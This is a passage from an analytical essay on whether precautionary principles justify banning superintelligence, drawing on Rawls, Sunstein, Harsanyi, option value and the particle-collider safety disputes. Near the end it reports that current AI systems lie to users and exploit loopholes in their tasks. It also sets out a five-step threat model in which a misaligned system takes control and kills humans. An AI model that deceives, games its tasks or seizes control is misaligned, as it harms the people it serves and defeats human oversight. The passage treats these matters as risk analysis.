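Gardiner argued that climate change meets all the conditions. The climate system is so complex that nobody can reliably predict the size, timing or distribution of the damage. The damage is likely to be severe and might be catastrophic. On the gains condition, he wrote that the cost of stabilising emissions is large in absolute terms but manageable for the world economy, especially compared with the potential cost of climate change.

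The last of these claims is the weakest. Sunstein finds it implausible that governments could care "very little, if anything" about what they would give up. Eliminating the worst case would require very large, immediate cuts in emissions, which he expects to raise energy prices enough to increase unemployment, poverty and suffering. Gardiner also changes Rawls's test by letting a government value the gains it forgoes, as long as it can manage without them, whereas Rawls's chooser hardly values them at all. If a loss only has to be manageable, or smaller than the possible catastrophe, far more precautions will qualify, including some that people would mind a great deal.

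Sunstein also describes the opposite danger, that the principle is trivial. If people care nothing for what they give up, they need no special principle to avoid a possible catastrophe, just as anyone would pay a dollar to remove one. The principle is therefore uncontroversial where its conditions hold completely, but it needs further argument where they hold only in part, as in nearly every real policy dispute.

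The philosopher Henry Shue supplied some of that argument. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, trace how he adapted Rawls's reasoning to the choice between ambitious and unambitious cuts in emissions. Rawls's choosers cannot revise their decision, and Shue thinks the same may be true of a generation that cuts emissions too slowly, since this might be "the last gamble possible". He also turned a question about prudence into one about morality, because the people who would pay for ambitious cuts are alive now and most of those who would suffer the catastrophe are not yet born. Shue asks whether the costs are acceptable to the people who bear them. If they are, refusing to pay exploits future people for the benefit of present ones. This condition is easier to satisfy than Rawls's gains condition, and the reason for easing it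 is that a person may gamble with their own life for a large prize but has less right to gamble with someone else's.

Steigleder and his co-authors accept that climate change might destroy civilisation, but they think this form of argument has led climate ethics into a dead end. Rawls's chooser is a single person with two well-defined options, whereas climate policy has many decision-makers, and nobody knows in enough detail what a working energy system without carbon emissions would look like or how to build one in time. An elected government that moves too fast may lose power to one that does nothing, and a country that acts alone may only drive its polluting industries abroad. The remedies may even carry catastrophic risks themselves. They conclude that climate ethics has to weigh risks against one another, which the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

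A ban on superintelligence is a clearer remedy than climate policy in one respect, because it doesn't require anyone to invent a new energy system. The problem of who decides remains, since no single person or government can choose for everyone, and a law that binds only some developers is not the same as nobody building superintelligence.

### Harsanyi's objection to maximin

In 1975, the economist John Harsanyi attacked Rawls's use of maximin. In his best-known example, a person in New York must choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Maximin selects the tedious job, however unlikely the crash is. Harsanyi thought this absurd and added that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street.

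Other economists made the same point by saying that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, since no gain, however large or likely, can make up for a slightly worse worst case. In Sunstein's example, one option offers a 99.9999 per cent chance of great wealth and welfare, and a terrible outcome otherwise. The other offers a 60 per cent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 per cent chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin selects the second, which almost nobody would want.

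The reply is that these examples do not meet Rawls's conditions, because the traveller knows that planes rarely crash and cares a good deal about having a better job. Sunstein adds that the charge of infinite risk aversion makes sense only if the chooser knows the odds. Someone who refuses a risk they know to be one in a million is extremely averse to risk, but refusing a gamble with unknown odds does not show how much risk a person would accept.

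Economists in the tradition of Leonard Savage deny that people are ever unable to assign probabilities. Milton Friedman thought that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal those probabilities. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors respond to cars and strangers, yet the dogs still face real uncertainty. He borrows another example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist pressed for a number could state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on it.

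Harsanyi treated every position in society as equally likely. This follows the principle of insufficient reason, under which people who know nothing about the probabilities should assume that they are equal. Sunstein calls the principle arbitrary, and applying it to superintelligence illustrates why. A person who lists two outcomes, extinction and survival, would give extinction a probability of one half. A person who divides survival into prosperity and stagnation would give extinction a probability of one third, although both have the same information.

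Harsanyi's objection regains much of its force when people know a range for the probability, which Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty. If experts are sure that the chance of a terrible outcome lies between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent but cannot be more precise, a government following maximin must still eliminate the risk at almost any cost. Sunstein believes that most regulatory problems are of this kind and that complete ignorance of the probabilities is rare.

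Maximin can also exhaust a government's resources. Sunstein imagines a society facing ten, twenty or a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability and as many lesser hazards of known probability, some of them extremely bad and 90 per cent likely. If it followed maximin, the society would spend heavily on preventing each possible catastrophe, and after the first it might have nothing left for the hazards that will almost certainly happen.

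*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends precaution by appeal to risk-avoidance, which gives bad outcomes extra weight even when the odds are known. The usual defence appeals to ambiguity-aversion, a dislike of gambles whose odds are unknown. The paper develops rules that give more weight to the worst case without ignoring other outcomes. If researchers someday established that superintelligence carried, say, a 2 per cent risk of extinction, Gardiner's principle would no longer apply, since its probability condition would fail, but a risk-avoiding government would still have a reason for caution.

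### What Sunstein concedes

Sunstein proposed replacements for the precautionary principle in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), with global warming as the main example. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who lack information about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. Under his Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, they should take special precautions against the worst outcomes when a catastrophe is possible. He defended the catastrophic principle by arguing that people tend to underestimate the expected value of catastrophic losses, that politicians tend to put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and that regulators sometimes have no probabilities to work with. This defense relies on biases that make people too careless about disasters, whereas his earlier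 critique had focused on biases that make them too cautious about new technologies.

He remained wary of maximin. In the abstract of *Maximin* (2020) he calls it "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being, and then describes four situations in which it is attractive:

- The worst case is very bad and not improbable.
- The worst case is highly improbable but so bad that its expected cost is still very large.
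- Very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, which statisticians would see as a "fat tail" in the distribution.
- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes at all.

When the worst case is probable enough or bad enough, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already recommend eliminating it, in which case maximin adds nothing. The rule adds something mainly when probabilities are unknown. Even then, Sunstein warns, it runs into difficulty, as it does with fat tails, if eliminating the danger would cost a great deal or destroy very large gains. A year later, in *Averting Catastrophe*, he went a little further and argued that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is too disastrous to contemplate.

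By 2024 Sunstein was deciding whether to follow maximin by asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by following the rule. Officials can often answer both questions without knowing any probabilities. Suppose that, compared with a ban, a new technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin favours the ban, but Sunstein would probably allow the technology, because a country can absorb a loss of $10 million and would miss $2 billion. If the possible benefit were $10 million and the possible loss $2 billion a year, he would find maximin much more attractive.

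Sunstein, who raised the paralysis objection, now concedes that strong protective measures against artificial intelligence are reasonable if the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "so be it".

Sunstein has kept the core of his earlier critique, however, which is that eliminating a worst case may impose high costs, create new risks or prevent what he calls miracles, uncertain outcomes with extraordinarily large benefits. He says that eliminating the worst cases associated with artificial intelligence would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He also observes that two earlier applications of maximin, Gardiner's to genetically modified crops and Elster's to nuclear power, now look badly out of date. Those examples should worry supporters of a ban, because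 careful philosophers thought that both technologies met the conditions for maximin. A strong protective measure need not be a ban, and Sunstein does not say that a ban on superintelligence would pass his test.

### The value of waiting

Sunstein's principle for irreversible harm rests on an economic argument that does not require maximin. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible decision gives up valuable flexibility if better information is on the way. A government that waits to dam a valley can still build after learning more about the valley's value, but once it builds, it cannot use what it learns. This loss of flexibility should count against building even if the government is indifferent to risk. Stewart wanted regulators to consider this benefit of keeping a choice open, known as option value.

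Suppose a project has a 0.9 probability of gaining 100 and a 0.1 probability of losing 500. Nobody can undo it once it is built, and waiting means losing 10.

| Choice | Value if safe (90%) | Value if dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −500 | 40 |
| Wait, learn which case holds, build only if safe | 90 | −10 | 80 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 90 | −510 | 30 |
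| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Building now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. Waiting and learning is worth 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, because the builder avoids the loss of 500. Waiting without learning is worth 40 − 10 = 30, which is less than building now. The information that arrives during the delay therefore raises the value of the best strategy from 40 to 80.

The calculation needs only rough probabilities. With these gains and losses, waiting and learning is better than building now if the probability of the dangerous case is above 2 per cent. A government that could only place the probability between 5 and 50 per cent would still know that it should wait. Sunstein calls this kind of reasoning breakeven analysis and recommends it for cases of bounded uncertainty.

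The value of waiting also depends on how long the answer takes to arrive. If each year of waiting lowers that value by another 10, waiting is worth 60 when the answer arrives after three years. When it arrives after five, waiting is worth 40, the same as building at once. A permanent ban is the worst choice in the table at these odds, because it gives up a project worth building even without further information. Option value is therefore a reason to pause while people learn something, and a reason against a ban that can never be lifted.

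This result changes if the dangerous case loses 5,000 instead of 500. Building now is then worth −410, much worse than never building. Waiting and learning is still worth 80, but only if the test is perfect. Suppose instead that the test never raises a false alarm but misses some dangerous cases. If the loss is 500, the test has to catch only 20 per cent of them for waiting to match building now. If the loss is 5,000, it has to catch 84 per cent for testing and then building to match a permanent ban, and if the loss is 50,000, it has to catch 98.4 per cent. The worse the possible disaster, the more reliable the evidence of safety must be before anyone should end a ban, which is a reason to set demanding conditions for lifting a ban on superintelligence. The *Statement on Superintelligence* raises a separate dispute over whether researchers could gather such evidence without building the system.

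In the economist Alan Randall's version of the precautionary principle, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a remedy should both protect people and produce evidence about the threat. When a remedy is more likely to produce evidence, a government should adopt it against less serious threats and on weaker existing evidence. By this standard, a pause with a funded programme of safety research is easier to justify than a ban of the same length without one.

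Until 2023, federal guidance gave American regulators similar advice. It told agencies to consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, while warning that delay also has costs. Sunstein points out that an agency should compare the costs and benefits of waiting, but the lack of data that makes waiting attractive also tends to make that comparison impossible.

### Superintelligence and Gardiner's conditions

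Superintelligence meets the probability condition fairly well. Sunstein asks whether the chance that artificial intelligence will produce horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing. Nobody has a record of past superintelligent systems from which to calculate a frequency, and experience with weaker systems may be a poor guide. Some supporters of a ban claim to know that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. If they are right, the condition fails, but a high probability of extinction is a good reason for a ban even without a precautionary principle.

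A critic might argue that the uncertainty is bounded, with the risk between, say, 1 and 10 per cent. This would also put the case outside Gardiner's principle, but the benefits would still have to outweigh the expected loss of life. Even a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, before counting future generations.

The realism requirement is harder to judge, because it depends on how much evidence makes a threat credible. Wang's doubts about control are some evidence of the threat, since his own laboratory is trying to build superintelligence. Steel's consistency test requires supporters of a ban to apply the same standard of evidence to disasters that the ban might cause.

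The gains condition is the most doubtful, because people who expect superintelligence to cure most diseases or end poverty care more than "very little" about those gains. Supporters of a ban can reply that Rawls's condition concerns only gains above the minimum that maximin secures. If a ban leaves ordinary AI in use, people keep the medical research and economic growth that ordinary AI already makes possible and give up only what superintelligence would add. This reply is weaker if the law defines superintelligence too broadly, as critics say the American bill does, or if one believes that only superintelligence could cure certain diseases.

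A temporary ban comes closer to meeting the condition, because it postpones most of the gains instead of destroying them. If humanity gets the same technology twenty years later, it still gets most of the benefits over the following centuries. But the postponed cure is worth nothing to a person who will die of cancer during those twenty years. Whether the chooser cares little for the gains therefore depends on who is choosing. A person with a fatal illness might accept a considerable risk of extinction for the chance of a cure, while a healthy parent might accept almost none.

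Shue's moral version of the argument bears on this disagreement because the companies that build superintelligence would impose the risk on billions of people who never agreed to it, including children. It is plausibly wrong to impose a risk of death on others merely because the expected benefits are large. But the benefits would also go to other people, and those who die waiting for them did not agree to the ban. The charge that one generation is exploiting another is weaker here than with climate change, because many of the same people stand to lose whether or not superintelligence is banned. With climate change, the people who bear the burdens of precaution and the people who would suffer the catastrophe mostly belong to different generations.

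Human extinction plainly meets the outcomes condition, but maximin favours a ban only if the worst outcome under the ban is better than the worst outcome without it. Extinction would remain possible under a ban, because rival states might build superintelligence anyway or an engineered pandemic might kill everyone. The worst outcomes of banning and building would therefore be equally bad, and maximin would rank the two options equally even if the ban made extinction much less likely. Yet if a ban reduced the risk of extinction from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, most people would consider that an overwhelming reason for it.

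A related rule that Peterson formulated in 2003 does even worse. It rules out any act that has a chance, however small, of an outcome worse than a fixed threshold. If extinction is worse than that threshold and is possible whatever people do, the rule excludes every option and produces the paralysis that Sunstein described.

Supporters of a ban can break the tie in two ways. They can invoke the realism requirement and argue that extinction is a credible outcome of building but not of banning. This may work against the scenario of a pandemic that only a superintelligent system could stop, but it fails if rival states are likely to build. Alternatively, they can argue that the ban makes extinction less likely, even if nobody can say by how much. This claim is reasonable and requires less knowledge than a full expected-value calculation, but it can't break a tie under maximin, which ignores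 probabilities. It fits better with Peterson's precaution axiom, under which the act less likely to be fatal is preferable, or with a risk-avoiding rule that gives extinction extra weight.

### Whether a ban can be irreversible

Calling superintelligence irreversible does not by itself distinguish it from a ban. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because nobody can turn back time. He distinguishes two meanings that are more useful, a loss of flexibility, which option value measures, and the loss of something distinctive or even unique, such as a species.

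If losing something unique counts as irreversible harm, a ban can certainly cause irreversible harm, because no later change of policy will bring back a person who died for lack of a treatment. Irreversibility alone is therefore too broad a condition for supporters of a ban, who have to require that the harm also be catastrophic or involve extinction.

The two choices differ much more in flexibility. Extinction ends all later choices, and so might a superintelligent system that nobody could switch off. Under a ban, people can still change their minds, because a legislature can repeal even a law meant to be permanent, and the knowledge needed to build AI would mostly survive in papers and researchers' memories. The usual effects of delay, such as idle data centres and engineers leaving for other work, are expensive but possible to reverse.

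A ban could nonetheless last much longer than the reasons for it. Lifting an international ban might require the consent of states that had come to benefit from it, and the inspectors would have an interest in keeping their jobs. A badly designed conditional ban could also become permanent without anyone intending it, because nobody could meet the conditions for lifting it if it stopped the research that could show a system to be safe.

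A government might also use its inspection powers to suppress all opposition, including any campaign for repeal. If such a government controlled the whole world, the loss of flexibility could approach that of extinction, though people might still overthrow it. A less extreme danger is that chips keep improving during the ban. Developers could then build much more powerful systems as soon as it ended, and the world would have less time to correct their mistakes than if progress had been gradual. A law could reduce both dangers by limiting inspectors' powers and lifting restrictions in stages, which would make the option to build later more valuable.

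## Particle colliders: how likely an extinction risk must be before precaution applies

Gardiner limited precaution to realistic outcomes, but this leaves open how much evidence makes human extinction realistic. That question was central to two disputes over particle colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island, which began operating in 2000, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, which the European laboratory CERN launched in 2008. Both smash particles together at nearly the speed of light so that physicists can study the fragments. Nobody doubted that destroying the Earth would be a catastrophe, and the remedy was simply to leave the colliders off. The disputes were therefore almost entirely about the knowledge condition.

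### The feared disasters and the cosmic-ray argument

Physicists considered three ways in which a collider might destroy the Earth:

- Vacuum decay: empty space may not be in its lowest energy state. A collision might tip it into that state, and the change would spread at the speed of light and make the universe uninhabitable.
- Strangelets: a collision might produce a clump of "strange matter", which contains a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. A stable clump with a negative charge could absorb one atomic nucleus after another until it had converted the whole planet.
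- Black holes: the LHC might create a microscopic black hole that grew instead of evaporating.

Kent (2000) observes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that such scenarios rely on phenomena for which nobody has evidence but which do not obviously contradict known physics. Theoretical arguments have convinced most physicists that no collider could produce negatively charged strange matter. Kent considers the rest of the strangelet scenario plausible if those arguments are wrong.

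The main argument that colliders were safe relied on cosmic rays, particles from space that have struck the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with far more energy than any collider can supply. If such collisions could destroy a planet, the Moon should have disappeared long ago. But *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) notes that a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass through the Moon without reacting, while a head-on collision in a collider could leave one moving slowly. Physicists at CERN therefore considered strangelets made in open space, which would slow down and end up inside new stars, where they could cause explosions. From the observed number of exploding stars, they put the risk at RHIC below two in a billion per year.

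Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out the other complication only in 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The flaw turned out to be harmless, but the experts who wrote the safety case had missed it.

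Johnson (2017) reports in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* that the reassurances about black holes changed more often. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make one, and in 2001 two teams of theorists calculated that the LHC might. CERN argued in 2003 that any black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation. No experiment had confirmed this effect, and a pioneer of the theory questioned it a year later. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano offered an argument that does not depend on evaporation. If fast-growing black holes were possible, cosmic rays would also create them in white dwarfs and destroy these dense stars, but astronomers can see that the stars survive. Johnson suspects that CERN was looking for reasons to support a conclusion it had already reached, and quotes CERN theorist John Ellis calling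 the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion". But honest researchers would also improve a safety case when critics found gaps in it.

### The lawsuits

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider. They alleged that it might destroy the Earth through a strangelet, a black hole or a reaction involving magnetic monopoles, and they cited European documents on the precautionary principle. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii rejected the argument based on those documents because they were not part of American law.

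The plaintiffs also relied on a federal statute that requires environmental review of "major Federal actions". The United States had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and had no vote at CERN. Gillmor held that this involvement was too small to give her jurisdiction. She dismissed the case without deciding whether the collider was safe, and left the debate to the political process.

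An appeals court upheld the dismissal in a 2010 ruling, reprinted in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010). It found that Wagner had no standing to sue because he had alleged only "potential adverse consequences", not the required "credible threat of harm". This amounts to a knowledge condition that speculative fear does not meet. But the judges did not explain what would have made the threat credible, and Wagner would have lost anyway because CERN was not a party to the case. According to Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), no lawsuit against the LHC had produced a ruling on the merits.

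Johnson later proposed that judges who cannot assess the physics should examine the people and the reasoning behind a safety argument. All five members of CERN's safety group came from CERN's own theory division, and about half the world's particle physicists do research at CERN, so disinterested experts were scarce. Judges should also be more sceptical of long chains of reasoning, which leave more room for wishful thinking.

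### Posner's calculation

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and legal scholar, tried to weigh RHIC's risks and benefits in *Catastrophe* (2004). *The Big One* (Parson 2007) sets out his calculation. Posner counted six billion deaths at $50,000 each and doubled the total to allow for future people, which made extinction a loss of $600 trillion. He put its probability at one in ten million per year, for an expected loss of $60 million a year. Including that expected loss over ten years turned RHIC's net benefit of $400 million into a net loss of $100 million.

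Changing the assumptions can reverse the result. With the CERN physicists' upper limit on the probability, the expected loss over ten years falls from about $500 million to $10 million, and the collider is worth building. But Posner had used an unusually low value for a life, arguing that people care less about very small risks. Parson finds this argument unpersuasive, and a conventional value would make the expected loss 40 to 100 times larger. With both changes, the expected loss is between $400 million and $1 billion, enough to cancel the benefit again.

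Posner had also treated upper limits on the probability as estimates of it. Kent stresses that the cosmic-ray evidence is consistent with a true risk of zero. Harvard's experimental physicists unanimously rejected Posner's figures when a writer for The Harvard Crimson asked about them.

Posner's "modest version" of the precautionary principle depends less on such figures. He argued that more wealth adds little to the happiness of people who are already rich, and so is unlikely to justify any added risk of catastrophe. This argument resembles Rawls's gains condition, and both are weaker if the technology would also cure diseases. Posner did not apply his version to superintelligent machines, which he set aside as decades away.

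### When the safety argument may be wrong

A report that puts a risk at one in a billion gives the probability of disaster only if its argument is sound. Ord and colleagues therefore add the risk that remains if the argument is flawed:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

In their example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk of disaster is 1 in 1,000.

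| Case | Probability of the case | Risk of disaster in that case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument sound | 999 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | about 1 in a billion |
| Argument flawed | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |

The total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

Mistakes are common enough to make this a serious concern. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced the same scrutiny as the leading ones. In 1954 an American nuclear test, Castle Bravo, released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted four to eight. Its designers understood the theory and knew that the stakes were high, but they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium that increased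 the yield.

The weakest figure in the example is the 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A flawed proof of safety doesn't make a machine dangerous, and other evidence may still make disaster very unlikely. If that risk were one in a million, the total would be only two in a billion. The calculation shows that nobody should accept the report's one in a billion as the true risk, but it doesn't show that the true risk is one in a million. Independent safety arguments also help, since all of them would have to fail at once. Giddings and Mangano's paper combines several such arguments.

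Mangano objected that he could apply a 1 in 1,000 chance of error to everything. According to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, Ord answered that the analysis concerns only experiments that threaten humanity's existence. This does not resolve the objection, because we first need a way to tell which experiments those are.

### The ruin argument

Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk and probability, and his co-authors argue in *The precautionary principle* (2014) that even small risks of extinction are unacceptable. Their main objection is to genetically modified crops. They compare extinction to what mathematicians call ruin, when a gambler loses everything and cannot keep playing. Anyone who accepts a small risk of ruin once has the same reason to accept it again, and the risks accumulate. If each trial has a 0.1 per cent chance of ruin, the chance of ruin within 1,000 trials is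 about 63 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and it approaches certainty as the trials continue.

They also treat the harm as infinite, because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can outweigh even the smallest chance of it. Proponents of an activity that risks such harm must show with near-certainty that it is safe. The harm condition is narrow, however. It excludes small-scale nuclear power, because an accident stays local, but includes modified crops, because they can spread and breed with wild plants. Daily Maverick (2019) asks whether the fear of ruin from crops is warranted. The argument depends on the answer, since it gives no reason to avoid a technology that carries no risk of ruin.

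The figure of 63 per cent assumes that the trials are independent, like spins of a roulette wheel. Runs of a collider are not independent if the uncertainty concerns a law of nature. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the laws of physics allow dangerous strangelets. The total risk from strangelets is then at most 0.1 per cent, even after a thousand runs, because if the laws do not allow them, no run can produce one. The risks from successive superintelligent systems are probably partly independent. All developers may face the same unsolved problem of control, but each new system gives somebody another chance to make a mistake.

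Treating extinction as infinitely bad creates a larger problem. Almost any act has some tiny chance of setting off events that end in extinction, so almost any act would have infinite expected harm. Taleb and his co-authors reply that crossing the road endangers one person, not the species, and that nature has survived trillions of disturbances as small as someone scratching their nose. They conclude that such acts have practically zero probability of causing ruin. But any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, still gives an infinite expected harm. Their reply therefore relies on a cutoff below which probabilities can be ignored, which their account of infinite harm does not allow. It also treats the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, which is the mistake that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the collider reports.

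### Mere possibility and Pascal's mugging

Manson objects that a rule triggered by the mere possibility of catastrophe also forbids the precaution. The collider debate provides a real example. Johnson reports that Stephen Hawking called the LHC "vital if the human race is not to stultify and eventually die out". If Hawking may be right, stopping the collider might also lead to extinction, so the rule forbids both running the collider and stopping it.

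Ord and colleagues answer a similar worry, that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Nobody can prove that it won't, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. Critics of the LHC, however, had pointed to specific theories about what the machine might produce. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed joked that there was a minuscule chance the LHC "might make dragons that might eat us up", since quantum mechanics rules almost nothing out. Johnson calls this a straw man because it doesn't address the theories the critics had raised.

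Tiny probabilities cause problems even when they do not cancel out. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Similarly, someone who wants to stop a technology can describe a disaster so large that its probability hardly matters. The philosopher Patrick Lin, interviewed in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017), gives the example of a worldwide catastrophe with a probability of 0.000001 per cent. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 80 lives. If one also counts a quadrillion future people, the expected loss rises to ten million lives, which would justify almost any sacrifice.

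### Three thresholds

One remedy is to ignore probabilities below a fixed cutoff, but proposed cutoffs differ enormously. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first tests if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. Kent argues that a limit of about one in 10¹⁵ per year would be needed to match existing policy on radiation hazards, even if future generations count for nothing. That is at least ten million times lower than the natural risk people already live with, since asteroids large enough to kill most or all people strike every 50 to 100 million years. It would also be very hard to show that an experiment meets Kent's limit, because the possibility of a mistake in the safety report would usually add more risk than the limit allows. And any cutoff lets a developer split one large risk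 into many that each fall below it, which is the danger described in the ruin argument.

Another possible threshold is a plausible mechanism for the disaster. This excludes pencils and dragons without requiring a probability, but physicists could describe the strangelet disaster step by step and still think it almost impossible. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999) reports that a committee of physicists reviewed the scenario that year and found "no credible mechanisms" for catastrophe. The threshold should therefore also require some evidence for the mechanism's steps, or at least no strong evidence against them.

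Support from experts is a third possibility, but the collider debate shows its limits. The physicists who assessed RHIC at first wrote that even an upper limit of about one in 10,000 on the risk of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the reassurance after Kent criticised it. Johnson reports that CERN officials had instructions to say the probability of disaster was zero instead of very small. Experts in a technology are not necessarily experts in risk, and they may have careers to protect. Kent wants experts with no stake in an experiment to help agree on acceptable risk limits well before it begins.

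### The evidence about superintelligence

The most-cited evidence of expert support is a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that 38 per cent of respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, has spoken of a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and Amodei of 10 to 25 per cent. No physicist at CERN gave a comparable estimate for the LHC. If CERN's director had put the chance of the LHC destroying the Earth at 10 per cent, that estimate would have justified keeping it off without any precautionary principle.

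Sceptics have good reasons to distrust these numbers. The survey's wording covers disasters short of extinction, 62 per cent of respondents gave a figure below 10 per cent, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer. Nobody derived the figures from observed frequencies or a tested model. Compton's figure of three in a million may have had no better basis. Kent learned through an intermediary that Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the bomb project, thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that the true risk was far lower. Scher and colleagues, who want a ban, describe a broad consensus in the field that catastrophe from AI is a significant threat. The survey supports only the weaker claim that a large minority of researchers consider the risk substantial.

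*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends such rough judgements, arguing that decisions about risk often have to rest on experts' qualitative assessments. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, for example, engineers had warned of the danger without large statistical trials. The paper also argues that Pascal's mugging is beside the point because the claimed probabilities for AI are "very far from tiny".

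Scher and colleagues also describe how AI could cause extinction. They explain that developers shape an AI system's behaviour through automated training, which adjusts billions of numbers, rather than writing it line by line. Nobody can reliably read the system's goals from those numbers. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals might take control from humans. It could then kill them deliberately to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. This mechanism has at least five uncertain steps: developers build such a system, it has dangerous goals, testing fails to reveal them, people cannot stop it, and its success leads to extinction.

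This mechanism has some empirical support, which the strangelet never had. Current AI systems sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts, and AI agents were involved in real incidents in 2026. This is evidence that training can produce unwanted behaviour and that testing can miss it, but much weaker evidence that a future system would seek control or succeed in taking it. There is also no reassurance like the cosmic-ray argument, because nothing comparable to superintelligence has occurred in nature.

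The computer scientist Dan Weld told Conn he was uneasy with the premise that AI has a significant chance of threatening humanity's existence. He thought the immediate danger depended more on a system's autonomy than on its intelligence. A fairly simple trading program at Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes, while AlphaGo, a far more intelligent program that plays Go, could not hurt anyone. Weld was speaking in 2017, before general-purpose agents became common, but his point still matters for the choice of remedy, because evidence that autonomous systems misbehave may justify restricting what they are allowed to do before it justifies banning more intelligent ones.

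Even so, the risk exceeds a cutoff like Compton's on fairly sceptical assumptions. If a sceptic gives each of the five steps only a 20 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened, the probability of all five is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. That is roughly a hundred times Compton's limit. A sceptic who considered the steps equally likely would have to put each of them below about 8 per cent to bring the total under the limit. The risk also meets the mechanism requirement, because some of the steps have evidence behind them and none conflicts with established science. It has substantial expert support, though experts don't agree on its size.

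The formula for flawed arguments also applies to arguments that predict disaster. If an argument implies a 99 per cent chance of extinction, but has a 50 per cent chance of being flawed, and the risk is 10 per cent if it is flawed, the overall risk is about 55 per cent. Allowing for flaws therefore makes confident predictions of either safety or disaster less extreme.

Some precaution is reasonable once a risk passes these thresholds, but the value of a ban depends on how much risk it removes. Keeping the LHC off would have removed its risk entirely, whereas a ban on superintelligence works only as far as developers obey it. Similarly, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told Conn that the attention people give a risk should depend on how much good that attention can do, as well as on the size of the risk. If a ban in one country lowered the chance of extinction by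 only a millionth of a percentage point, its supporters would again be multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

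## A Hawaii bill and a claimed international duty: precaution written into AI law

Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider cited European documents on precaution in a Hawaii court, but those documents had no force in American law. In 2024 Mike Gabbard, a Hawaii state senator, tried to write the precautionary principle into state law on artificial intelligence. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), argues that the principle already binds every country, and that governments therefore have a duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Gabbard used a strong version of the principle and the professors mostly a weak one, but neither approach would by itself ban superintelligence.

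### The Hawaii bill

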